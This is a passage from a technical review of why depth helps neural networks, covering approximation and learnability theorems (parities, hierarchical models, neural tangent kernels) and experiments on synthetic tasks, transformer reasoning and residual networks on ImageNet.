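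*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) limits the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and allows any width above a minimum. It assumes that the target's parts are normalised, so that a Lipschitz part passes on no more than the largest error it receives. The target's Lipschitz constants therefore cause no growth in the error bound, but the approximating network's norms do. For Lipschitz parts with two inputs, each level needs a norm of order ε^(−6) to reach error ε, or about a million for ε = 0.1. These norms multiply across levels, giving about 10^18 for three levels and 10^60 for ten.

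To limit this growth, Huang and colleagues build each part from wide networks with few layers. They replace Yarotsky's deep squaring network, for example, with one hidden layer of k units, whose error is at most 1/(2k²) and whose norm is at most 3 for every k. The table compares the resulting rates for trees with Lipschitz parts. The number of examples is where each rate reaches a squared error of 0.1, without constants or logarithms:

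| Result | Rate, 8 inputs | Examples, 8 inputs | Examples, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber, sparse networks | n^(−1/2) | 100 | 100 |
| Jacot and colleagues, Lipschitz constants | n^(−2/7) | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Huang and colleagues, Frobenius norms | n^(−1/20) | 10^20 | 10^62 |
| Best possible without known structure | n^(−1/5) | 10^5 | 10^513 |

For eight inputs, the guarantee by Huang and colleagues is worse than the best one that ignores the tree. It becomes better only for trees with at least 128 inputs. Huang and colleagues say their rates may not be optimal, and the tree does help within their method, which gives n^(−1/39) without it. The first two rows look independent of the number of inputs only because the table omits constants. These constants depend on the number of stages and, in the bound by Jacot and colleagues, contain the product of the stages' Lipschitz constants.

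Jacot and colleagues found that their bound was about ten million times too large on trained networks, although it shrank at roughly the right rate as the number of examples grew. Their theorem also assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training finds the best possible balance between fit and R. Even for one hidden layer, finding the exact optimum of such a penalised problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In their experiments they used only an ordinary penalty on squared weights, and they suspect that large training steps kept the Lipschitz constants small.

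## Proofs about what training can find

Nearly all the proofs so far assume that training finds the best weights or comes close. For the pseudorandom functions, no efficient procedure can find such weights. Theorems about gradient descent show more precisely which functions deep networks can learn, and whether extra layers make learning easier or harder.

### Representing a function is not learning it

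In *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) divide the error of a learning algorithm into approximation error and learning error, which combines estimation and optimisation error. They show that a single property can make a family of targets hard both to approximate with simple models and to learn by gradient descent.

Parities are the standard example. The target is the product of an unknown subset of n input bits, each written as +1 or −1. There are 2^n possible targets, and any two are uncorrelated over random inputs. If a fixed function has values between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all these targets add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 2^(−n), or about one billionth for n = 30.

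Gradient descent depends on such correlations. If h is the network's output and f the target, the derivative of the squared error with respect to a weight w is the average of 2(h − f) × ∂h/∂w over the inputs. The target affects this average only through its correlation with ∂h/∂w, and ∂h/∂w itself doesn't depend on the target. The gradient is therefore almost the same for nearly every subset, so following it cannot reveal the right subset. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) prove that, for a class of simple problems, the gradient carries negligible information about the target whatever the architecture, so adding layers does not help.

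One hidden layer of n ReLU units can compute any of these products, so approximation error is not the obstacle. Each example gives a linear equation for the unknown subset, and solving slightly more than n of these equations usually identifies it. The examples therefore contain enough information, and only methods that learn from averages over the data fail.

### Targets that give training no start

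Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent also fails on Telgarsky's sawtooth. They label alternating stripes of width 2^(−n) with +1 and −1. For n = 30, a network with about 30 layers of two units can compute these labels, but training from a standard random start makes no useful progress:

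1. At the start, the derivative of the network's output with respect to any weight changes only gradually as the input changes. Let K be its Lipschitz constant.
2. On two neighbouring stripes this derivative has nearly the same values but the labels are opposite, so the contributions almost cancel. With one input, the correlation over the whole interval is at most K/2^(n+1), or about 5 × 10^(−10) × K for n = 30.
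3. The gradient is therefore tiny and the weights hardly move. The network stays close to its starting point, where the same argument applies to the next step.

The weak standard of approximation in the general theorem requires only a loss slightly below that of always answering 0. If depth-3 networks cannot meet this standard on a target, gradient descent on deeper networks cannot meet it in a polynomial number of steps either. This is because depth-3 networks can approximate any gradually changing function, including the derivatives in step 1, so a target that correlated with one of these derivatives would also correlate with some depth-3 network.

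The theorem assumes smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and exact gradients averaged over all possible inputs. It also fixes the number of input variables and allows the depth-3 networks a width exponential in that number, so it applies only to extremely steep targets. Training on small batches is harder to analyse. Malach and colleagues cite a proof by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that suitable networks, trained on one example at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm.

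The theorem also doesn't cover the targets of Eldan and Shamir or of Daniely's 2017 paper, which depth-2 networks seem able to approximate slightly. But Malach and colleagues have a related result for the parity of entry-by-entry products, the function behind the separation by Safran and colleagues. Although a small depth-3 network can represent this function, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn it without knowing which positions count. Such an algorithm receives only averages over the data, with limited precision.

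In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied distributions with a fractal structure, which deep networks can express efficiently and shallow ones cannot. They proved that gradient-based training is likely to fail when most of the distribution lies in the fine details. They conjectured that deep networks can in general learn only what shallower ones can approximate reasonably well, and the 2021 theorem proves part of that conjecture. Separations in which shallow networks fail completely are therefore poor explanations for the success of trained networks. Better candidates are separations in which a shallow network can approximate the target a little and a deep one can approximate it almost perfectly.

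### Gradients as products over layers

Depth can also obstruct training on easier targets. In a chain of 50 layers with one unit each and no activation function, the output is w₅₀⋯w₂w₁x, and its derivative with respect to w₁ is x times the product of the other 49 weights. If every weight is 0.5, this product is about 2 × 10^(−15), and the first layer barely learns. If every weight is 1.5, the product is about 4 × 10^8, and an ordinary training step changes the weights far too much. These are called the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. The error bounds use a product over layers to describe the worst case, but in this chain the product, multiplied by x, is the actual gradient.

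A residual connection changes each layer's factor from w to 1 + w. The product over 49 layers is then 1.6 for w = 0.01 and 0.6 for w = −0.01, but it is again 4 × 10^8 for w = 0.5. Residual connections therefore help only while the corrections w stay small.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, demonstrated the effect in linear networks, which have no activation functions. When the initial weights were close to zero, a network of depth 4 made visible progress only after about 65,000 steps, and one of depth 8 still seemed stuck after 100,000. Both made progress immediately when each layer started close to the identity, passing on its input almost unchanged, as in a residual network.

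This helps explain how engineers can train very deep networks, but not why a deep network would have a lower error than a shallow one that was already easy to train.

### Faster training without new functions

Depth can also speed up training. Linear networks are useful for studying this, because extra layers do not let them compute any new functions, so any change in speed is an effect on optimisation alone. If the network has one output, its matrices multiply to a single vector w. Arora and colleagues show that, for small steps and initial weights near zero, one step of gradient descent on a network of depth N changes w by about

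−η × ‖w‖^(2−2/N) × [g + (N − 1) × (the part of g along w)],

where η is the step size and g is the gradient for depth 1. At depth 3 and ‖w‖ = 8, steps are 16 times as long as at depth 1, and 48 times as long in the direction of w. Because w starts near zero, this is the direction in which training has moved so far, so depth acts like momentum. At ‖w‖ = 0.001 the first factor is only 0.0001, which is the vanishing gradient problem again.

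Longer steps help when one part of the problem has limited the step size for the rest. Suppose training must move one weight from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, and the loss is the fourth power of the error, divided by 4. With step size η, each step multiplies an error Δ by 1 − ηΔ². The initial error of 10 diverges unless η is below 0.02, so the initial error of 1 shrinks by less than 2% on the first step and ever more slowly after that. In a network of depth 2, steps become about ten times as long once the first weight is near 10, when its error no longer limits the step size. With squared error, the largest safe step size does not depend on the size of the errors, so a large error in one weight does not slow the other.

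Experiments on 2,565 readings from gas sensors agreed with this analysis. With the step size tuned separately for each network, extra layers slightly slowed training on squared error but greatly sped it up on fourth-power error. Plain gradient descent at depth 3 was faster than two established acceleration methods, AdaGrad and AdaDelta, at depth 1, but considerably slower than a third, Adam. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, replacing each matrix in the fully connected layers with a product of two matrices increased the number of weights by about 15% and made training considerably faster. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes this replacement as a practical technique for nonlinear networks.

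Faster training can lower the error that a network reaches in a fixed amount of training. But the best achievable error of a linear network is the same at every depth, so faster training can't explain an advantage that a deeper network still has over a shallower one after both have finished training.

### When training barely moves the weights

When the weights of a very wide network barely change during training, as in the L^6 bound by Li, Guo and colleagues, training amounts to fitting a linear model to fixed features. The architecture affects the result only through the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the kernel has an eigenvalue for each frequency k at which a function can oscillate. Patterns with small eigenvalues take more data or longer training to learn.

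Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove that for fully connected ReLU networks with 3 or more layers, these eigenvalues fall like C × k^(−d) at high frequencies, where k is the frequency and d is the input dimension. Depth 2 has the same rate after a small modification. Adding layers changes only the constant C, so in four dimensions, doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalue by 16 at any of these depths.

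The rate depends on how sharply the kernel changes when two inputs are almost identical. Let t be 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. With one hidden layer, the kernel drops from its maximum in proportion to √t. Adding a random ReLU layer replaces t by t minus a much smaller term, so the drop is still proportional to √t. A layer of threshold units would replace t by a multiple of √t, and the next such layer would replace that by a multiple of t^(1/4). Depth would then change the rate, but gradient descent cannot train the inner layers of such a network because a threshold has slope zero almost everywhere.

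Bietti and Bach also tested these kernels on images, with 50,000 training examples. Accuracy for depths 2 to 5 stayed between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST and between 90.50% and 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST. They point out that depth might still help convolutional networks in this regime. For fully connected ReLU networks, the result implies that any large benefit of depth must come from features that change during training.

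Malach and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can do slightly better than guessing on a family of targets if and only if some linear model on a manageable number of fixed features can. Doing slightly better than guessing on such a family therefore never requires depth, although learning it accurately may.

### Separations that include training

Proofs that follow changing features through training are difficult, and most cover at most three layers. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Itay Safran and Jason Lee (2022) and Yunwei Ren, Mo Zhou and Rong Ge (2023) proved separations between depth 2 and depth 3 that take training into account. Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee (2023) and Yatin Dandi and colleagues (2025) studied targets composed of two simpler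 functions, which depth-3 networks learn efficiently, doing better than depth-2 networks and kernel methods. For any fixed depth, Dandi and colleagues also proposed targets that they conjecture require a deeper network, but their guarantee that a network can learn these targets is only partial and conditional.

For deeper networks, the main difficulty is to find something that guides the lower layers before the upper ones compute anything useful.

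### Labels for the intermediate steps

In Daniely (2026), *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, the data provide this guidance. Each example has n yes-or-no labels, which for a picture might range from "dark region" to "leaf". The labels form a hierarchy that the learner does not know. The lowest labels are simple functions of the input, and higher ones are simple functions of labels below them, where "simple" means that the label is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K. This includes any function of K lower labels.

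The learner is a residual network that trains one layer at a time, from the input upwards. Each layer after the first adds a correction W₂σ(W₁x + b) to its input x. The weights W₁ and b keep their random initial values, and training changes only W₂, which starts at zero. Untrained layers therefore pass on their input unchanged. Each stage of training is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. For fixed K, Daniely proves that the required numbers of examples, units and training steps are polynomial.

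Errors could still build up between levels. After the first stage, the outputs for the lowest labels have the right signs, but an output might be 0.1 where the label is 1. The next label up is a simple function of the signs, but may not be a simple function of the raw values. More layers solve this because each one further reduces the loss on labels the network already predicts correctly, until the outputs are close enough to 1 or −1.

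With a million examples, the theorem requires more than 510 residual layers per level of the hierarchy, even with the most favourable constants. For K = 2, the bound on the test error also contains a factor of at least 10^12, divided by the number of examples.

The hierarchy can describe very complicated functions. For any circuit of polynomial size, one can choose labels that give its intermediate values, and the network then learns the final output as well. This result therefore depends heavily on having the right labels. Daniely argues that people do supply such labels, because the internet contains huge numbers of them, from very simple to very complex. In a simplified model, a teacher reveals random majority votes over the gates of a circuit, and Daniely proves that enough of these votes form a learnable hierarchy.

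However, the theorem requires every example to come with all of its labels, and Daniely notes that real examples usually come with just one. The theorem also doesn't prove that shallow networks would fail. Daniely states that some of these targets require polynomial depth, but that claim depends on unproved conjectures about circuits.

### The random hierarchy model

Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model in 2024 to study hierarchical data with a single label per example. The model is a grammar with L levels, in which each symbol has m rules and each rule replaces the symbol with s symbols of the next level. Each example starts as a randomly drawn label. One of the label's rules replaces it with s symbols, each of those is replaced in the same way, and this continues until there are s^L tokens. No two symbols share a replacement, so anyone who knows the rules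 can work back from the tokens to the label. The learner gets only the tokens and the label.

From experiments and a heuristic argument, Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that a deep network needs on the order of m^L examples and a shallow one on the order of m^(s^L). For m = s = 2 these formulas give:

| Levels L | Tokens | Deep network: 2^L | Shallow network: 2^(2^L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
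| 5 | 32 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

At L = 5, generating a string involves 31 choices between two rules, so each label has 2^31 possible strings. The 2^32 examples for a shallow network are therefore about as many as it would need to memorise every string for two labels.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove the half of the conjecture about deep networks. A convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time by gradient descent, learns the label from a number of examples equal to m^L times a factor polynomial in the other quantities. With four symbols per level and L = 5, one part of this factor is 640, which raises the number of examples from 32 to about 20,000, before constants and logarithms. The half about shallow networks remains unproven.

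The bottom layer learns to predict the label from the first s tokens alone. The best such prediction is the probability of each label given those tokens. Groups of tokens that come from the same symbol are called synonyms. They give the same probabilities, so the trained layer maps them to nearly the same output. The next layer can then use these outputs in place of the hidden symbols one level up and repeat the procedure. At the bottom level, the probabilities for groups that are not synonyms differ by about m^(−L/2), or 0.18 for m = 2 and L = 5. Estimating a probability to within ρ takes about 1/ρ² examples, so distinguishing these groups takes about m^L examples.

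Ren, Dandi and colleagues describe three informal conditions under which training one layer at a time should work for hierarchical data:

- **Correlation.** The label correlates with the lower-level parts of the data.
- **A clean signal.** A lower layer that fits this correlation does not also try to fit parts of the target that only higher layers can express. Otherwise it acquires a bias that later stages cannot correct, and errors may grow from layer to layer.
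- **Identifiable features.** By fitting the signal, the layer learns features that the next layer can use.

More specifically, the formal theorem assumes that no group of symbols is too rare in the first position and that groups that are not synonyms differ sufficiently in their label probabilities. Ren, Dandi and colleagues verify this for randomly drawn rules in one range of sizes. A grammar with two symbols, in which 0 becomes 00 or 11 and 1 becomes 01 or 10, violates the second assumption. The label is then the parity of all the tokens, so the first pair alone contains no information about it and the bottom layer has nothing to learn.

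When the assumptions hold, errors do not multiply from layer to layer. Each layer applies fixed random features before its trainable weights. These features make nearby inputs almost identical and distant inputs almost perpendicular, which in effect rounds each input to the nearest symbol, much as two ReLU units can restore values near 0 and 1. The accuracy a layer needs from the one below depends only on the logarithm of its own target accuracy, so making the target a thousand times stricter adds about 7 to the natural logarithm.

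The learner does need to know s to group the tokens correctly. Training one layer at a time also differs from ordinary practice, in which all layers train together. Ren, Dandi and colleagues cite an example by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which layerwise training fails. In Allen-Zhu and Li's line of work, training the higher layers corrects errors in the lower layers' features, but the proof uses a highly specialised algorithm.

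### Constant against logarithmic depth

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both halves of a separation for a different family of targets. They describe it as the first such result to compare constant with logarithmic depth and include training. Their targets are deep quadratic functions, whose inputs are +1 or −1. With eight variables, the basic example is

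f(x) = (1/√3) × [(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈].

If all inputs are 1, f is (2 + √2 + 1)/√3, about 2.55. Changing x₁ to −1 makes the three terms 1, 0 and −1, so f falls to 0. Over random inputs, each of the three levels contributes a third of the average square of f. With d variables there are log₂ d levels, and the general definition allows a different, unknown pairing at each level.

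A deep network can learn the levels in order, using the shorter products to find the longer ones. The first layer finds the four products of two variables, out of 28 possible, that correlate with the target. Multiplying these four by each other gives only six candidate products of four variables, out of 70 possible, and the second layer keeps the two that correlate with the target. The third layer multiplies those two. If the target were only the product of all eight variables, which is a parity, the lower layers would have no signal to learn from.

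In the proof, each layer forms every product of up to D of its inputs, where D = 2 for these functions, and gives each product one trainable weight. Training fits one weight at a time to fresh examples and sets it to zero if it remains small. If two products represent the same function, the first to train accounts for the whole correlation and the second gets weight zero, so duplicates do not multiply in later layers. The bound on the number of examples grows like d^10, up to logarithms. For eight variables it is about 4 × 10^10 per layer before constants and logarithms, although there are only 256 different inputs.

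The other half of the proof shows that networks of constant depth cannot even approximate these functions:

1. At least a third of the target's average square comes from products of √d or more variables. Different products are uncorrelated over random inputs, so a polynomial of degree below √d misses this part entirely.
2. A smooth activation function is close to a polynomial of modest degree on any limited interval. Replacing every activation in the network with such a polynomial turns the whole network into a polynomial, whose degree is at most the product of the degrees used in the layers.
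3. Outside their intervals these polynomials can become enormous. The proof therefore chooses the intervals from the last layer back to the first, making each one wide enough that inputs outside it are too rare to matter.
4. For constant depth, the total degree is at most a power of log d, which is eventually far below √d. The network's root-mean-square error is then at least 1/4, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

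"Eventually" can mean extremely large d. At depth 3, with all constants set to 1, the bound on the degree is (ln d)^60, which drops below √d only when d exceeds about 10^348. A sharper proof might lower this threshold considerably.

The learning result uses a special architecture and trains it one layer at a time, and one weight at a time within each layer. Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained network into a more ordinary one of depth log₂ d + 3, but they do not show that standard training would find it. The lower bound for constant depth applies to networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, not ReLU, and only when each layer's spectral norm is at most a very small power of d.

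The theorem depends on its limit on the weights, because a shallow network with large weights can represent the target. Each product is a parity, so one hidden layer can compute it with as many ReLU units as it has variables. The whole target therefore needs only d log₂ d units at depth 2, which is 24 for eight variables and 10,240 for 1,024. Smooth units with large enough weights can imitate these ReLU units as closely as desired. Ren, Wang and Lee point out that standard random initial weights satisfy their limit, but weights can grow during training. No one has proved whether gradient descent on a shallow ReLU network could find the solution with large weights.

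## Experiments on artificial tasks whose structure is known

The theorems on learning hierarchies mostly cover specially built networks trained one layer at a time. Experiments on artificial tasks test whether ordinary training behaves similarly. The experimenter writes the rule that produces the labels, and so can change one property of the rule at a time to find which one makes depth useful. These experiments usually use small networks, and they cannot show that photographs or sentences have the same property.

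### Learning a random hierarchy

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, trained networks on the random hierarchy model, the grammar with L levels in which each symbol has m interchangeable replacements of s symbols each. They trained all layers together by ordinary gradient descent on small batches. Every network was wide enough to fit its training data, and widening it further did not improve the test error, so a lack of units does not explain why the shallow networks failed.

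Fully connected networks of depth 2 had to see a fixed share of all possible inputs just to bring their error down to 70% of the error of random guessing. Convolutional networks of depth L + 1, whose filters matched the groups of s tokens, reached 10% of that error with about n × m^L examples, where n is the number of labels. With eight labels, eight symbols per level and eight replacements of two symbols each, the numbers are:

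| Levels L | Tokens | Possible inputs | Examples for the deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |

The reported shallow results are for two levels, with inputs of four tokens. The enormous gaps in the lower rows rest on assuming that shallow networks keep needing the same share of the inputs, which seems plausible but is an extrapolation.

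The matched filters explain only part of the advantage. Deep fully connected networks, which have no information about the groups, needed about 2^L times as many examples as the convolutional ones. For three levels, that is roughly 33,000 examples, still a tiny share of the 16.8 million. Fully connected networks of depth L and depth 6 had about the same test error, so extra depth beyond the hierarchy made little difference.

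To see what the hidden layers represent, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of tokens with synonyms and measured how much each layer's output changed, relative to how much it differs between two unrelated inputs. A value of 0 means that the layer's output is the same for synonyms. With enough data, exchanging synonyms at the lowest level no longer changed the output of the second and later layers, and layer l + 1 was the first whose output was unaffected by exchanges at level l. A person would work back from the tokens to the label in the same order. The layers became insensitive to these exchanges at the same number of examples at which the test error fell.

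Two further experiments kept the hierarchy and the matched architecture. The first used rules under which no group of tokens, at any level, made one label more likely than another. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even when they trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The second used networks in the regime where weights barely move, and their error stayed well above zero even with almost all the data. Deep networks therefore need more than a hierarchy and enough layers. The lower levels must also correlate with the label, as in the proof by Ren and colleagues, and the layers must learn new features.

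A procedure that took one gradient step per layer and then grouped similar outputs needed fewer examples than training all layers together, by a factor of about 2.8 for eight symbols.

Cagnetta and colleagues also apply their formula to CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives an estimate of 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, comparable to what modern image networks need. This is weak evidence that images have such a hierarchy, because nobody measured the number of levels or synonyms in them, and a fourth level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15.

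### Local and global features

Depth can lower test error on one simple rule and raise it on another. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Is deeper better?*, used normally distributed inputs with two kinds of label. A "local" label is the sign of the product of a few fixed inputs, for example 2 out of 500. A "global" label is the sign of a sum of such products over all positions, so every input contributes. They tuned the learning rate for each network and trained until it made no mistakes on the training data, so differences in test error reflect which perfect fit training reached.

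On local labels with products of two or three inputs, networks with seven hidden layers (depth 8) did better than networks with one (depth 2). A deep network with about 100,000 weights outperformed a shallow one with about a million, although for products of three inputs it needed a large training set. On global labels, the shallow networks did better. For products of two inputs, with 10,000 examples and width 500, increasing the depth to 11 lowered the test error on local labels and raised it on global ones.

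Approximation error cannot explain the result for local labels, because the shallow network could represent the rule exactly. Four ReLU units in one hidden layer can compute |a + b| − |a − b|, which has the same sign as ab. Training found a worse solution that also fit the data.

As a control, Mori and Ueda used labels that depend on a single input or on the sum of all inputs. Both rules are linear, and a rotation of the inputs turns one into the other. The results for the two were nearly the same. A linear classifier did best, and shallow networks did slightly better than deep ones. Whether a rule is local or global therefore matters only when it involves products of inputs.

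They also computed the predictions of the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. The kernel failed almost completely on the local labels at both depths. On the global label with products of three inputs, the kernel for seven hidden layers worked and the kernel for one did not, the reverse of the result for trained networks. Symmetry probably explains why the kernel for one hidden layer failed. A sum of triple products changes sign when every input changes sign, and with one hidden ReLU layer and negligible constants b, the only functions with this symmetry that the kernel can learn are linear.

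### A narrow range of depths for compositional solutions

Even when a target has a known compositional solution, training may find a different solution. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small fully connected networks to predict a pixel's colour from its coordinates. Their main targets were pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by selecting among mutated networks. The networks that generate these pictures are sparse and have reusable parts, such as units that respond symmetrically to left and right.

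Their compositional score is the share of nonzero weights that can each be changed alone without making the picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. After training a network, they repeatedly removed one unit from each pair that responded almost identically and retrained the rest. In one case, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. The resulting networks scored at least 0.05 on every picture, while networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored 0. When they added or removed up to three layers, the score peaked at a depth that depended on the picture and fell quickly at smaller and larger depths.

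The score measures a network's internal organisation, not its error. Ordinary training can reproduce these pictures closely without finding a compositional solution, so the score's narrow peak does not show that accuracy is best over an equally narrow range of depths. A high score could also come from weights that hardly affect the picture.

Do and colleagues' theory is less convincing than their measurements. They claim that a target with P parts has no compositional solution with fewer than log₂(P + 1) hidden layers, and that such solutions become rarer with each additional layer. They test this on pictures that are sums of three stripe patterns, each switched on or off by an input. The theory requires at least two hidden layers here, but the target is linear, so one hidden layer of three units can pass the inputs through and the output layer can add the patterns. They also claim that nearly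 all solutions are compositional at the predicted optimum, but their table gives the share there as 0.0026, and the formula used to calculate it gives only an upper bound.

### Smooth functions and the limits of training

Experiments on smooth functions test a different prediction, since theorems guarantee that suitable deep networks approximate these functions very accurately. *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020) compares trained ReLU networks with compressed sensing, which writes the target as a sum of polynomials and looks for a solution with few significant terms. Both methods used up to about 1,000 exact values of a known function.

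For a very smooth function of eight variables, compressed sensing reached nearly eight correct digits, while no network got more than three. Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The networks were trained in single precision, and training stopped at a mean squared error of 5 × 10^(−7), which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0007 on the training points, or about three digits. Compressed sensing ran in double precision, with a tolerance computed from the true function. But on other smooth functions, networks trained in double precision to a loss a billion times smaller still rarely got more than four digits. These networks fitted the training points far better than the rest of the function.

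The best depth depended on the width. Adcock and Dexter label their networks by a number L that leaves out one hidden layer and the output layer, so the depth is L + 2. On the eight-variable function, they increased L while keeping its ratio to the width fixed. Results improved when the ratio was at least a tenth and worsened when it was a twentieth or less. The deeper networks were also wider, so the effect of depth alone is unclear. On a second, less smooth function, networks with the same width of 20 did far better at depth 12 than at depth 3, and the best networks had about a fifth of the error of compressed sensing. Networks of depth 22 and width 800 trained on a rapidly oscillating function of one variable fitted the data but produced spikes between the data points.

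Training can miss a solution that needs very few weights. One example is a target that is 1 where the inputs sum to at least zero and 0 elsewhere. A ReLU network with five nonzero weights can approximate it, but an error of 0.001 requires weights of about a million. The trained networks' weights stayed far too small, and the networks never got beyond two digits of accuracy. Ten layers that each multiply by 4 could in principle produce the same factor of about a million, but training did not find that solution either.

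Adcock and Dexter respond with a "practical existence theorem", which specifies a network and a training procedure that together provably match compressed sensing. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to functions of infinitely many variables. The error after m examples is of order m^(1/2−1/p), up to logarithms, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly the later variables lose importance. No method can do better on this class of functions. For p = 1/2 and m = 1,000, the rate is about 0.00003.

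In these theorems, the hidden layers have fixed weights, set by hand to compute polynomials, and training adjusts only the last layer. The networks are much wider than they are deep. They in effect carry out the polynomial method, so they share its weakness on functions with jumps. The theorems therefore show that the data and the architecture allow high accuracy, which points to the usual training as the cause of the gap. For networks in which every layer is trained, Adcock and colleagues expect current proof techniques to give an error bound of m^(−1/2) at best, or about 0.03 in the same example.

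### Reasoning tasks with many steps

The clearest advantage of depth over width comes from tasks with long chains of dependent steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) tests transformers on combining shuffles of five objects, the task that probably no fixed number of layers can solve at every length. The models trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles and had to give the combined result after each one. One series had width 512 and 6 to 24 layers, the other 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each shape, the researchers took the best run and recorded the longest sequence at which it was still at least 95% accurate. Their fitted formulas, with n for this length, are

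layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, and n = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7.

The weights in a transformer layer usually grow with the square of the width, so 24 layers of width 512 have about as many weights as 6 layers of width 1,024. That allows a comparison at equal size:

| Layers | Width | Relative size | Length from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 1 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 4 | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | 4 | about 310 |

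Using the extra weights to add layers gives sequences about ten times as long. The width formula is based on only four widths, so extrapolating it would be rash. The depth formula agrees well with theory, in which 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. Length grows slightly more slowly with each added layer in the trained models than in this construction, but the trained models start from fewer layers and use fewer at every length tested.

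Models that write out their steps can still benefit from depth. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes transformers of two sizes, with 4 to 20 layers, trained on artificial school mathematics problems. All of them wrote down their calculations, but a 4-layer model of width 1,920 did worse than deeper ones. The likely reason is that a model has to work out which quantities the answer depends on before it writes anything. The training solutions contained only the necessary calculations, not this planning, so the models had to learn to do it internally. A simple classifier could identify these quantities from a model's internal state with about 95% accuracy or better.

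Writing out intermediate steps can replace almost all of a model's layers when each step is a simple lookup. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) considers questions that chain k facts, each using one of R relations such as "teacher of". Without written steps, its constructions need either a very wide feed-forward step or token lists whose length grows like R^k, which is 65,536 for 16 relations and four facts. With written steps, one layer is enough and the length grows in proportion to R. Trained models that wrote their steps answered four-fact questions almost perfectly, but the evaluation supplied the correct earlier steps, so mistakes could not accumulate.

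Much smaller differences in depth can also matter. In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024), a one-layer transformer could memorise but struggled with a reasoning task that a two-layer transformer learned. On a task that combined reasoning with generalisation, models with one or two layers did no better than chance, while a three-layer model solved it perfectly.

Graph problems are a counterexample. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) compares models with similar numbers of weights on tasks such as deciding whether a graph is connected. Shallow, wide models were as accurate as deep ones, and faster to train and run. Each token described all the connections of one node, and for counting small patterns the width needed grew roughly in proportion to the graph's size. At that width, a single token has room for information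 about every node, so the model can do in parallel the work that a narrow model must do in stages. Such widths are practical for small graphs but not for very large ones.

### When the structure predicts the benefit

The number of levels in a target predicts the useful depth well in two of these cases, the random hierarchy and the shuffles. In both, each level depends on the one below, and a network with too few layers needs an impractical number of examples or units. Graph connectivity also has many dependent steps in the worst case, but the width needed to avoid them was practical.

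Compositional structure alone predicts much less about when depth helps. Both of Mori and Ueda's labels are compositions of simple functions with few inputs, and the global one has more levels because it adds up all the products. Counting levels would therefore predict that depth helps more with the global label, but the experiment found the opposite. One difference is that the local label depends on only a few of the inputs. Deep networks may be better at finding those inputs, but these experiments did not test that explanation separately.

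## Experiments that vary depth on images, language and control

Nobody knows the rule that determines the right answers for photographs, text or robot control, so experimenters can vary only the network and its training. Much of the disagreement between experiments arises because they hold different things fixed when adding layers, such as the number of weights or the training settings.

### When added layers raised the training error

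By 2015, deeper image networks tended to be more accurate, but only up to a point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each depth came in a plain version and a residual version, in which a connection skips every two layers. At a given depth, the two versions have the same width and the same number of weights. These are their error rates on new photographs:

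| | Depth 18 | Depth 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The plain 34-layer network had a higher error on the training photographs than the plain 18-layer network throughout training. With residual connections, the deeper network had the lower training error.

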